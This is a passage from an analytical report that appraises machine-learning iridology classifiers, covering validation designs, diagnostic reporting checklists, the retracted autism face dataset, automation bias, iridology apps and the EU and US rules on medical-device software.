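The control tests in the section on patients and controls can expose a shortcut, but the chart also predicts where in the iris each disease should appear, and that needs a separate test. Researchers could photograph both eyes of every adult who comes for routine tests of blood sugar, kidney function and the heart, before anyone knows the results. They would use one kind of camera and leave the pupils undilated. Then they would divide the iris into equal pieces, train a separate program on each piece for each disease, and test all the programs at clinics that had supplied no training data.

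| If the explanation is | Each disease should be detectable | At new clinics | With the iris hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | In most pieces about equally | Accuracy usually falls | Accuracy may stay high |
| A real iris signal unrelated to the chart | In many pieces, or in places the chart does not predict | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| The chart | Only in the piece for the right organ, and in a different piece for each disease | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls to chance |

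The heart allows an especially clean comparison because the charts place it only in the left iris, between 2 and 3 o'clock. The matching piece of the right iris, between 9 and 10 o'clock, comes from the same person, with the same age, medicines, clinic and camera, so almost any shortcut would appear in both eyes. If a model could detect heart disease from the left piece but not the right, that would be hard to explain without the chart, although the researchers would have to rule out lighting that fell differently on the two eyes.

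The experiment would have to be large. If 3.2% of the adults without a diagnosis turned out to have diabetes, as in the earlier screening example, finding 100 of them would require testing roughly 3,100 people. A cheaper first step could use existing data. Google's first study had nearly 159,000 photographs of undilated eyes for development, with HbA1c results for many of the patients, and 27,415 patients in other states for testing. Training one program on the pancreas zone and others on equal pieces elsewhere in the iris would show whether the pancreas zone predicts blood sugar control better than the other pieces do. The photographs from Los Angeles also come with kidney and liver results, but most of those patients had dilated pupils, which leave only a narrow ring of iris to divide.

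## What reporting standards and appraisal tools can detect

An accuracy figure is hard to judge when a paper leaves out who the patients were, who labelled the pictures or how the researchers split the data. Authors use reporting checklists, such as STARD 2015, STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI, to make sure they include such details. Readers use appraisal tools, such as QUADAS-2 and PROBAST+AI, to rate the risk of bias, which is the risk that the design or analysis has pushed the reported accuracy away from the true one. DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist for a later stage, when staff first use a program in patient care.

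| Instrument | Published | Use | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | 2015 (first version 2003) | Reporting a study of a diagnostic test's accuracy | 30 items |
| STARD-AI | September 2025 | The same, for tests that use artificial intelligence | 40 items |
| TRIPOD+AI | April 2024 | Reporting a program that estimates a person's chance of disease | 27 items |
| QUADAS-2 | 2011 | Rating the risk of bias in studies of diagnostic tests | 4 domains |
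| QUADAS-3 | February 2026 | Replacement for QUADAS-2 | 4 domains |
| PROBAST+AI | March 2025 | Rating prediction programs and the studies that test them | 34 questions |
| DECIDE-AI | May 2022 | Reporting a program's first small-scale use with patients | 27 items |

Authors who follow DECIDE-AI report who used the program, how often users disagreed with it, and what errors and harms occurred. These are the right things to study once a program is known to work. Such a study could find that an iris program was easy to use and popular with staff even if its answers were random.

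### What authors have to disclose

The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* gives the full wording of STARD 2015. Authors who follow it report how they found participants and whether they enrolled them consecutively, at random or by convenience. They describe the index test and the reference standard in enough detail for someone else to repeat both. They also report whether they chose the cut-off in advance and whether the readers of each test knew the result of the other, and they include a table comparing the two tests' results. The checklist has no item on training data or test sets, so authors could follow all of it without explaining how they split their data.

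*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist with 18 new or changed items, developed through surveys and a consensus process with more than 240 people. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the checklist, counts 4 of these items as revised and 14 as new.

Several additions apply directly to iris classifiers. Authors report the source of the data (item 11) and who labelled the data, including those people's experience (item 12). For the kiosk program, this would show whether an iridologist supplied the labels. Authors also describe training, validation, testing and external evaluation, with sample sizes (item 15b), and state whether the disease is as common in their data as among the people who would use the test (item 28).

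Leakage can still go unnoticed because item 15b does not specify whether the sample sizes refer to people or pictures. If Velia and Saputro had reported 119 training pictures and 28 test pictures, they would have given the sample sizes, but a reader would still not know whether the same 49 people appeared in both groups.

TRIPOD+AI covers any program that estimates whether someone has a disease or will get one, whether it uses a neural network or a simple formula. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* (Collins, 2025) lists what researchers should report, including which clinical decision the program supports, where the data came from, how the data were used for training and testing, and whether others can get the code. One item in the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* covers confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. An iris classifier for diabetes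 falls under both TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI. REFORMS, which Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, is a 32-item checklist for machine learning in any science (*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*).

### What appraisers rate

A reviewer who uses QUADAS-2 rates a study in four domains: patient selection, index test, reference standard, and flow and timing. In the *Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies-2 (QUADAS-2) checklist*, the questions on patient selection include whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample and whether they avoided a case-control design, in which known patients and healthy people are recruited separately. Most diabetes studies of the iris fail the second question. Whiting (2025) reports that other publications have cited QUADAS-2 more than 12,000 times.

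QUADAS-2 works less well for machine learning programs. It asks whether the index test was interpreted without knowledge of the reference result. Reviewers will usually answer yes for a program, because no person read the pictures. But if the program was trained on another photograph of the same patient, labelled with the diagnosis, it is no more blinded than a reader who has looked at the patient's file.

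*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the flow and timing domain of QUADAS-2 with one on analysis. Reviewers now describe an ideal trial before they rate any study, and they rate each accuracy figure separately instead of the whole study. Separate ratings suit iris papers, where one study may report an accuracy from one setting and a sensitivity from another. The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3 over QUADAS-2, which most existing reviews used.

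QUADAS-AI, a version of QUADAS for artificial intelligence, has been in preparation for years, and *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) still lists it as in development. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty* used QUADAS-2 because QUADAS-AI was only a draft, whereas *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* applied QUADAS-AI as if it were finished. A QUADAS-AI rating may therefore rest on questions that the tool's developers will later change.

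For now, PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of these tools for finding leakage. It has separate sets of questions, 16 about how researchers built a program and 18 about how they tested it. The next table shows where each fault from earlier sections could be detected.

| Fault | STARD-AI item where authors would disclose it | Question in QUADAS-2 or PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
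| An iridologist supplied the labels | 12, 16a, 16b | Is the reference standard likely to classify the disease correctly? (QUADAS-2) |
| The researchers chose features before splitting the data | 15b, if they give the order of the steps | Did they repeat every development step in each round of resampling? (PROBAST+AI) |
| The same person is in the training and test data | 15b, if they count people as well as pictures | Is there evidence that they avoided leakage? (PROBAST+AI) |
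| The test data contain invented patients | 15b | Did they test on data without a correction for unequal groups? (PROBAST+AI) |
| An input gives away the diagnosis | 15a | Would the inputs be available when someone uses the program? (PROBAST+AI) |
| The study compares long-standing patients with healthy volunteers | 8, 10, 26a, 28 | Did the researchers avoid a case-control design? (QUADAS-2) |
| Patients and controls had different cameras | 13, 25 | Did they measure the inputs in a similar way for everyone? (PROBAST+AI) |
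| The percentages contradict each other | 30 | None |
| The method has no valid basis | None | None |

### Appraising one iris study

Samant's thesis is a fair test of these tools because a thesis has room for details that a journal article would cut. The table below covers its main experiment, which had 338 people. The item descriptions follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a copy of the form filled in for a study of sound recordings.

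| STARD-AI item | What the thesis gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14, devices and processing | An infrared iris scanner, and each step from photograph to cropped zone | Reported |
| 15b, development and testing | Three ways of ranking 180 measurements, 90 combinations, ten-fold cross-validation | Reported, but the accuracy is sound only if Samant ranked the measurements again in each round |
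| 16a, reference standard | Blood glucose after a fast and two hours after a meal | Reported |
| 26a, severity of disease | Seven years with diabetes on average, and under two years for 35 of the 180 | Reported |
| 28, match with the intended users | 53% of participants had diabetes, far more than in any population a clinic would screen | Failed |
| 29, external evaluation | No test on people from another place | Missing |
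| 30, table of results | Accuracy of 89.63% beside a "maximum" sensitivity of 98.8% and specificity of 96.87% | Failed, because one program cannot have all three |

The thesis is fairly well reported. It explains how Samant took the pictures, measured blood sugar and built the program.

Samant's study does worse on QUADAS-2. The risk of bias in patient selection is high because Samant recruited known patients and healthy people separately. Iuliano and colleagues add that the study was not prospective, meaning the researchers did not plan the data collection before carrying out the tests. For the index test, reviewers check whether the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance. Reporting the best of 90 combinations is a similar problem, so the risk is at least unclear and probably high.

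The reference standard has a low risk of bias, because a laboratory measures glucose in the same way whatever the iris looks like. The flow and timing domain covers the interval between the two tests, whether everyone had the same reference test, and whether the analysis included everyone. The interval matters little here, because people who have had diabetes for seven years would still have it if the blood test came some weeks after the photograph.

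A single high risk-of-bias rating is enough to make a study's reported accuracy doubtful. The Australian reviewers could only rate the journal papers' risk as unclear. Unlike QUADAS-2, PROBAST+AI has a question that would cover whether Samant repeated the feature ranking in every round of cross-validation. If not, repeating it could noticeably lower the reported accuracy of 89.63%.

A study can report its methods openly and still be clearly flawed. Ahmed and Yaseen state in their 2026 abstract that they varied the number of folds to improve performance. They could cite that sentence for item 15b, although the practice inflates the estimate. They also calculated 112 features but don't give the number of people in the abstract, and a reader needs both to judge the risk of overfitting. Damodaran and colleagues give more detail in their abstract, naming the diabetes clinic in Chennai, the phone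 model and the clip-on lens. But 81% of their test set had diabetes, and detailed reporting doesn't correct that problem in a study of screening.

### Does any list ask whether the method could work?

Every instrument in the first table has an item that comes near the question, but none requires anyone to answer it.

| Instrument | Closest requirement |
|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | Scientific and clinical background, with the intended use of the test |
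| STARD-AI | The same, plus whether the test is new or established |
| TRIPOD+AI | Why the program is needed and which decision it supports |
| QUADAS-2 | Whether the test matches the question that the reviewers set out to answer |
| QUADAS-3 | A description of the ideal accuracy trial |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the inputs were suitable, similar for everyone and available in practice |
| DECIDE-AI | The medical problem, the current practice and the program's earlier results |

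A paper can satisfy the background item even if its background is wrong. *Prediction of Coronary Artery Disease Using Machine Learning Techniques with Iris Analysis* (2023) cites the accuracies reported by Samant and Agarwal and by Rehman's team in its related work section, and concludes that iridology "has been shown to be effective" for early diagnosis. The masked trials contradict this, but a journal editor could still mark the item as complete because the paper includes a scientific background. Hapsari, Miswanto and colleagues (2022), in *Modified Gray-Level Haralick Texture Features for Early Detection of Diabetes Mellitus*, begin their abstract by stating that the iris "can record all organ conditions", along with psychological disorders, as if this were established.

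A method could pass every check and still have nothing to do with the chart. Suppose researchers photograph every adult who comes to a clinic for a blood test. They use one camera, split the data by person, test one program that they chose in advance and publish everything. The people with diabetes average 60 years old and the others 50, each with a standard deviation of 12. A program that did nothing but estimate age perfectly from the photographs would have an AUC of about 0.72. That figure would correctly measure how well the program separates the two groups. An appraiser could answer all the questions in QUADAS-2 and PROBAST+AI favourably, because none of them concerns a comparison with age alone, which the clinic could learn by asking patients.

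There is a good reason to leave plausibility out of the checklists, which have to serve every kind of test. Reviewers who could reject a study because its premise sounded odd might also have rejected the first reports that eye photographs carry signs of anaemia. Requiring authors to report what earlier masked tests of the same idea found would avoid that danger. They could do this in a paragraph, and anyone who used iridology's chart would have to mention the kidney, gallbladder and cancer trials.

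Earlier evidence affects how likely a positive study result is to be correct, just as the prevalence of a disease affects how likely a positive screening test is to be correct. Suppose there are 100 proposed signs of disease with as little support as the zones on an iris chart, and 2 of them are real. If studies detect a real sign 90% of the time and wrongly report a useless one as real 20% of the time, they will produce about 1.8 true positive results and 19.6 false ones, so roughly 8% of the positive results will be correct. If better reporting and appraisal cut the false positive rate to 5%, that share would rise to about 27%, but most positive results would still be wrong. If 50 of the 100 signs were real, about 95% of the positive results from the same careful studies would be correct.

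### How well researchers follow the lists

Journals can encourage authors to use a reporting list or require it. In February 2016 the journal *Radiology* made completed checklists mandatory. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, scored the journal's diagnostic accuracy studies from before and after the change, 39 from 2015 and 27 from 2019. The median score rose from 18 to 19.5 of the 29 items they checked. The improvement was uneven:

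| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram showing how many people took part at each stage | 38% | 96% |
| Whether participants were a consecutive, random or convenience sample | 56% | 93% |
| Reference standard in enough detail to repeat | 62% | 63% |
| Whether the assessors of the reference standard were masked | 26% | 37% |
| How the researchers handled inconclusive results | 28% | 22% |
| Planned sample size and how they decided on it | 5% | 11% |
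| Table of test results against the reference standard | 5% | 11% |

The average score rose by 2.2 points. About 1.3 of those points came from the diagram, the type of sample and the basic facts about participants, which are all easy for an editor to spot. Only 3 of the 27 later papers included the table of results, which a reader needs for the arithmetic checks described earlier.

Stahl and colleagues had no journal without the rule to compare over the same years, so other changes in the field between 2015 and 2019 could also have raised the scores. They did find higher scores than in their earlier study of *European Radiology*, which endorses STARD without requiring it. Case-control studies and studies that enrolled patients as they came had the same median score, 18.5, although their risks of bias differ greatly. The researchers also left out the item on why authors chose their reference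 standard, one of the most important items for iridology, because when a paper gave no reason, they could not tell whether its authors had omitted it or had no alternative standard.

Results from other fields are similar. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported 66% of the STARD items on average. Five of the studies mentioned following STARD.

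Studies of machine learning do worse. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 papers, published between 2020 and 2023, on predicting how ill COVID-19 patients would become. Papers that used machine learning met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items, and papers that used conventional statistics met 38.1% of the items on the older TRIPOD list. The comparison is unfair to machine learning, because TRIPOD+AI has extra requirements and did not come out until 2024. Even so, 38% is a poor score on a list available since 2015. These were also better studies than most, because the review included only those with external validation. Only 16 of the 53 papers claimed to follow TRIPOD, and 7 supplied a completed checklist.

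Publishing a reporting checklist does not seem to be enough to ensure that researchers follow it. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026) describes a check of joint replacement abstracts from two successive 18-month periods against four TRIPOD+AI criteria. None met all four, and fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval in either period. Good reporting also does not guarantee thorough testing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, 41 of 75 studies of sepsis programs were well reported, but only 3 of the 75 described a prospective evaluation.

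### Box-ticking and the reply to it

These results support the complaint that checklists become box-ticking. The STARD-AI form has a column for the page where each item appears, and an author can fill it in even if the study was done badly. The sound study's completed checklist lists a paragraph for most items but has nine empty lines, including those for sample size, registration, protocol, funding and data availability. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) warns that STARD-AI's length may put people off using it.

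Checklists are also weak at detecting selective analysis. Collins cites a study of 306,888 AUC values from about 97,000 abstracts, in which unusually many values were just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few were just below. Some researchers had probably adjusted their analysis until the result passed a round number. A paper can describe the final analysis perfectly and omit earlier attempts. Readers can detect this only if the researchers registered a plan beforehand, but in *Radiology* only 19% of studies had a registration number, up from 3%.

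The people who write reporting checklists claim less for them than critics suppose. Collins calls the checklists reminders of the minimum that a paper should contain, and says that TRIPOD+AI is neither a guide to designing a study nor a tool for judging one. He adds that the paper is often the only tangible evidence that a study took place. Moons and colleagues, who wrote PROBAST+AI to help people judge studies, report that reviews have consistently found that most studies of AI prediction programs were poorly conducted and poorly reported.

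Supporters of reporting standards also favour enforcing them over just endorsing them. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* reports that the journal *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* requires authors to upload a completed checklist and instructs its editors to make sure they do. The EQUATOR Network advises authors to start using STARD early in their research, and the STARD form has space to explain any omissions. Researchers can now measure compliance in a standard way with the scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025).

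The supporters have the stronger argument for iris classifiers, because many of the doubts in earlier sections come from missing facts. Velia and Saputro don't report how they split their 147 pictures, and Yohannes doesn't report who decided which hearts were diseased in the set of 110. One sentence in each paper would have been enough. Even the sound study's nine empty lines are useful, because they show a reader exactly what to ask its authors for.

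## How the claims gain authority

An accuracy figure for an iris classifier usually reaches the public in stages. Engineers publish it, other engineers try to beat it, reviewers copy it into tables and journalists report it. By then, readers no longer see the details they would need to judge it.

### From engineering papers to the news

Many iris classifiers first appeared at engineering conferences. Maujean and colleagues list two heart programs from the International Electronics Symposium and Herlambang's liver program from a conference on information technology, computer and electrical engineering. Reviewers there can judge the image processing but may not know about the masked trials of iridology. Authors often present iridology as established. In 2012 Chaskar and Sutaone reported 72% to 75% accuracy for diabetes and called iris analysis "one of the most efficient non invasive diagnosis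 methods". Yashodhara and Ranasinghe, who reported 85% in 2021, wrote that the iris "depicts a picture of the health condition of the bearer".

Medical journals have also published such work. Bansal's team described its diabetes program in the *International Journal of Diabetes in Developing Countries*, and Samant and Agarwal published their 2018 papers in two journals of medical computing and engineering.

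The Skeptic's *Machine learning without critical thinking only encourages tech pseudoscience* (2026) traces the problem to the questions engineers ask. They ask what they can do with machine learning and how to make it better, faster and cheaper, but are less likely to ask whether it suits the task.

Later researchers cite the published figure as a benchmark. Some of the comparisons that Maujean and colleagues criticised used studies that the reviewers had excluded for a high risk of bias, and some authors reported the earlier results incorrectly. A researcher who treats 87.5% as the score to beat can publish a result of 88% without asking whether the pancreas zone reflects the state of the pancreas.

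The Australian review seems to attribute some of one study's results to another. Its table of excluded studies gives seven results for Padmasini's diabetes program. Four of them are identical to results the reviewers list elsewhere for Samant and Agarwal's 200 people. Padmasini's team probably quoted them for comparison, and the reviewers mistook them for new findings. Anyone who counted successes from both tables would count the same experiment twice.

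Reviews of computer-aided iridology don't all endorse it. Iuliano and colleagues describe a 2021 review by Esteves and colleagues, which reported that iris photography and analysis had advanced considerably between 2014 and 2019 but that methods varied widely. A 2023 review by Alphonse and colleagues concluded that the technique remained outside accepted medical practice and had not been shown to be more reliable than ordinary iridology.

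A reader can still quote a review's figures without its conclusion. For example, the Australian reviewers' figure of 96 to 99 correct results per 100 people comes from an appendix table marked "not clinically relevant". Quoted alone, it would look like a government endorsement.

News coverage removes more of the context. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, ran a story from the news service India Science Wire about Samant and Agarwal's study of 338 people. The writer called iridology an "emerging field of medicine" and described the cropped zone as the part of the iris that corresponds to the health of the pancreas. The story repeated the study's inconsistent figures for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity without comment. It quoted only Agarwal, who said the team was thinking of developing a portable device for people without medical training to use.

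Clinicians may also come across the idea in conference abstracts, such as the one by Damodaran and colleagues, which have little room to address the questions raised in earlier sections.

### The children's face dataset

The best-documented case of a bad dataset spreading through the literature is in autism research. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and from elsewhere online. He uploaded more than 2,900 of them to Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share data for machine learning, and labelled half autistic and half not autistic. The Transmitter's December 2025 article *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* describes most of this case.

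Nobody had examined the children. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, points out that no one can confirm which of them are autistic without identifying each child. She told The Transmitter that she thought the dataset was "absolute bonkers" when she saw how Piosenka had made it. Gail Alvares of the Kids Research Institute Australia doubts that the families had agreed to let the pictures be used for research. When a Kaggle user raised the same concerns, Piosenka replied that all the pictures were public and that he was trying to help detect autism early.

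The labels recorded little more than where Piosenka had found each picture. A program that reproduced the labels could have learned to tell photographs on autism websites from other photographs of children. The COVID-19 X-ray programs had the same problem. Bishop also notes that the children's poses, expressions and lighting varied widely, which would have made any real facial difference harder to find.

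Kaggle removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service, which Piosenka acknowledged in a comment in May 2022. He then put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted copies on Kaggle. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous critic of research fraud, describes one copy that had grown to 3,374 pictures. Researchers kept publishing, and The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the data.

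In autumn 2025 Springer Nature was looking into one of these papers when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, alerted it to another that contained "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. Both papers had used Piosenka's pictures. The publisher then searched its own catalogue and decided to retract 38 papers, conference papers and book chapters. It also removed the text of all but one, leaving only the retraction note and details such as the title and authors.

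Other publishers acted more slowly or less severely. Some issued an expression of concern, which warns readers but leaves the paper in place. The table combines The Transmitter's account with Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026) and the journals' notices:

| Publisher | Publications | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 38 | Retractions from November 2025, nearly all complete by March 2026 |
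| IEEE, the engineers' association | 25 | Expressions of concern |
| Wiley | 3 | Retracted two in 2023, during an unrelated investigation |
| PLOS | At least 2 | Retracted and removed in December 2025 |
| Elsevier | Total not published | Retracted some, and issued an expression of concern about a paper in *Heliyon* in April 2026 |
| JMIR Publications | 1 | Expression of concern in January 2026 |

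Springer Nature and IEEE published at most 63 of the 90 or more publications, so at least 27 came from other publishers. In March 2026, dozens of papers were still available with no notice attached.

The notices raise different objections. The editors of *Heliyon* wrote that the dataset reportedly included children without an autism diagnosis and gave no information about consent. The authors replied that they had not known of these concerns. JMIR's *Expression of Concern* (2026) mentions only doubts about the validity of the data. *Frontiers in Computational Neuroscience* had withdrawn a paper on diagnosing autism from children's faces in May 2023, long before the wider wave of retractions. Its *Retraction* (2023) states that the study design could not justify the conclusions and that the authors disagreed with the decision.

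Tim Kersjes, who leads Springer Nature's work on retractions, told MedPage Today that editors and peer reviewers should have caught the problem. The publisher's automatic checks look for problems such as plagiarism and missing trial numbers, and cannot verify whether a child in a photograph has a diagnosis. He also said that many of the papers came from computer science journals and conferences, where people may be less alert to ethics and privacy than in psychiatry or paediatrics. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, contrasts Kaggle with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, whose staff validate all new data before adding them to its databases.

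Papers on other diseases have also relied on data of doubtful origin. Smut Clyde describes a set of 1,024 "stroke faces" collected from Google Images that includes duplicates, celebrities and drawings. *Scientific Reports* has attached a warning to a paper on early stroke detection that used the set. In 2026 Gibson, White, Collins and Barnett examined two popular Kaggle tables of patient data, one for predicting stroke and one for diabetes. Teams led from 32 countries had built prediction models on them. In June 2026 a journal retracted one of the resulting papers because nobody could confirm where either table came from or whether it was valid.

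Iris papers have not faced comparable retractions. Maujean and colleagues found none of the studies in their review in the Retraction Watch database of withdrawn papers. But some iris classifiers use similar material, such as the pictures that Hareva's team took from electronic books or the internet.

### Does machine learning revive discredited sciences?

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, argue that such cases have a common cause. Their main example is physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from the face. Researchers have recently claimed to predict sexual orientation, personality, criminality and dishonesty from pictures or video. Wang and Kosinski, for instance, reported classifying sexual orientation from profile photographs with 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women, and took this as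 strong support for a theory that prenatal hormones shape both the face and sexual orientation.

Andrews and colleagues accept that such classifiers can be accurate, even on new pictures, but object to what researchers infer from the accuracy. All real data contain patterns, some from the world and some from how people collected and labelled the data, and a classifier will find either kind. To support a theory about faces, researchers must rule out other explanations for the accuracy, and Andrews and colleagues found that the studies they examined had not done so. In one study that claimed to detect autism, drug addiction and criminality, every example of an autistic face appeared to show someone with a chromosomal disorder.

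They also dispute the idea that a program is objective because it learns from data without a theory. Someone still has to choose the categories, pictures and labels, and if the theory behind those choices is never stated, nobody tests it. Early physiognomists also claimed to be neutral. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, wanted to gather facts without any theory that might prejudice him. Developers of iris classifiers make a similar argument when they promise to remove the subjectivity of human readers, but the chart they use to decide where to crop is itself a theory.

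Andrews and colleagues write that a classifier trained on labelled examples predicts the judgement of whoever labelled them. This fits iridology less well. It is true of a program trained on iridologists' opinions, but a blood glucose test measures something that exists whatever anyone believes, so Samant's program could in principle have learned a real sign of diabetes. The label "criminal", by contrast, depends on what the police and courts decide.

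*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) similarly objects that medical neural networks infer diseases from symptoms without using any knowledge of how the diseases cause them. This does not show that a test fails, and neither does the lack of a mechanism in iridology. Sublime argues more convincingly that developers use good scores to justify systems whose basic premise nobody has checked.

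Researchers who test discredited ideas can reasonably reply that a scientist who refuses to test an idea because of its bad reputation cannot learn whether the reputation is deserved. Wu and Zhang, who had reported 89.5% accuracy in recognising convicted criminals from photographs, explain in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) that they had expected machine learning to refute physiognomy. According to VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*, Kosinski distances his work from physiognomy but does not dismiss the practice altogether.

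Even critics of the autism dataset agree that the link between facial features and autism is a legitimate subject of study. Alvares considers it valid because the face and the brain develop at around the same time before birth. She says this research requires a large, controlled set of photographs, given with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis. But she and Bishop both say that nobody can diagnose autism from facial features.

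The reply works only if the test could have shown the idea to be wrong. Wu and Zhang used photographs of 1,856 people, half of them convicted criminals, and deliberately kept human judgement out of the assessment. But the convictions already depended on it, and differences between the two sets of photographs could have produced the reported accuracy.

*A Replication Study* (2019) repeated Wang and Kosinski's approach to predicting sexual orientation from faces, using 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. A neural network was right for 68% of men and 77% of women, which confirmed the original finding that the photographs contain information about orientation. Another program was right for 63% of men and 72% of women even when the same faces were so heavily blurred that little remained except brightness and colour. This weakened the explanation based on the shape of the face, because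 grooming, lighting or lifestyle could account for much of the result.

Iridology deserves the same treatment as physiognomy and is easier to test, because a blood test or scan can show whether an iris reading was right. The masked trials were sound tests of a doubtful idea, and any of them could have supported iridology. A classifier study without a comparison zone is less able to show that the iridology chart is wrong.

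### Does an AI label make people trust a diagnosis?

Iuliano and colleagues write that digital imaging and AI have given iridology a "technological veneer", which people may mistake for scientific progress. This is plausible, but experiments on whether technical presentation makes claims more persuasive have produced mixed results.

In 2008 McCabe and Castel asked students to read short articles with faulty reasoning. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities use the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning as better when the article came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. Michael and colleagues repeated the test in 2013, in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, they found that the brain scan had little or no effect.

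Technical wording may have more influence than pictures. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of them. Non-experts found the explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying with the neuroscience, but neuroscientists did not.

An AI label can even reduce trust. In 2024 Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI program or a doctor using AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and were less willing to follow it.

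In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. No group received the same suggestions from a human colleague, so some of the effect may come from a tendency to follow advice from any source.

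These experiments did not involve iridology, and people who download an iridology app are probably less sceptical than a random sample. The experiments suggest at most that an AI label doesn't reliably persuade the public, but a health worker who already relies on a program may follow it when it is wrong. That risk matters for a device like the one Agarwal described, whose users would have no medical training and no easy way to notice a mistake.

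### Iridology apps

Companies already sell AI iridology to the public, mostly as entertainment. IrisInsight's *AI-Powered Iridology* advertises an iPhone app that examines a photograph of the eye and divides the iris into 12 zones matched to body systems. A basic reading is free, and 15 detailed readings with "personalized recommendations" cost $9.99. The company says the app is for "educational and entertainment purposes only" and cannot diagnose disease, and it gives no accuracy figure.

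*My Iris*, another phone app, offers AI readings of personality, emotions and relationships, and its makers also describe it as "not a medical tool". In *What is Iridology?*, a guide for health practitioners and photographers, the vendor eye.photo promises to explain how AI "enhances traditional eye reading practices".

*Health Test* makes a more medical claim with simpler technology. The app costs $3.99 and appears in the Medical category of Apple's App Store. Users photograph an eye and mark the dark spots by hand, and the app lists the organs and tissues that are "affected according to the iridology chart". The makers say it can indicate weak organs, including the heart, kidney, liver and pancreas.

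A user can check whether such an app is consistent. In the McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, the science writer Jonathan Jarry describes trying an app that reads character from the face. It compared him to a bear and gave him a "choleric-melancholic" temperament. When he took a second photograph in the same clothes and lighting, but smiling, it compared him to a horse and called him "sanguine-phlegmatic". Someone with an iris app could photograph the same eye twice, a few minutes apart. If the app reports a weak liver only once, its result depends on the photograph. Getting the same result twice would show that the app is consistent, but not that it is accurate.

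The disclaimers also have a practical purpose, because regulators often look at what a maker says a product is for when deciding whether it counts as a medical device.

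## How diagnostic software reaches users where regulators are weak

The United States and the European Union both treat software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease. Two apps could run the same iris program, and only one might need a review, because their makers describe them differently. A maker's wording matters even more in countries where the regulator has few people to check what is on sale.

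### When software counts as a medical device

US law defines a device partly by its intended use "in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this exception in *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version.

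The EU definition also covers preventing, monitoring and predicting disease. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of representatives from every member state, revised its advice on software in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). Regulators infer a product's purpose from its label, instructions and advertising. The rules cover phone apps and software for people without medical training.

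In the EU, the risk of harm determines a device's class but not whether software counts as a device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers certify most class I products themselves, while an independent body must assess products in the higher classes.

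The Medical Device Coordination Group classifies a program that looks for melanoma in skin images as class III. An iris program marketed as finding cancer would probably be in class III too, and one for diabetes would be in at least class IIa. The group's examples of class IIa devices include one that analyses the position of the vertebrae or the stiffness of the arteries to prevent illness. An iris app marketed as finding weak organs before they fail would be hard to distinguish from that device.

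EU law requires clinical evidence for every medical claim. Without that evidence, a manufacturer may not make the claim or CE-mark the software as a medical device. The CE mark shows that a product meets EU rules.

### Wellness as a way around review

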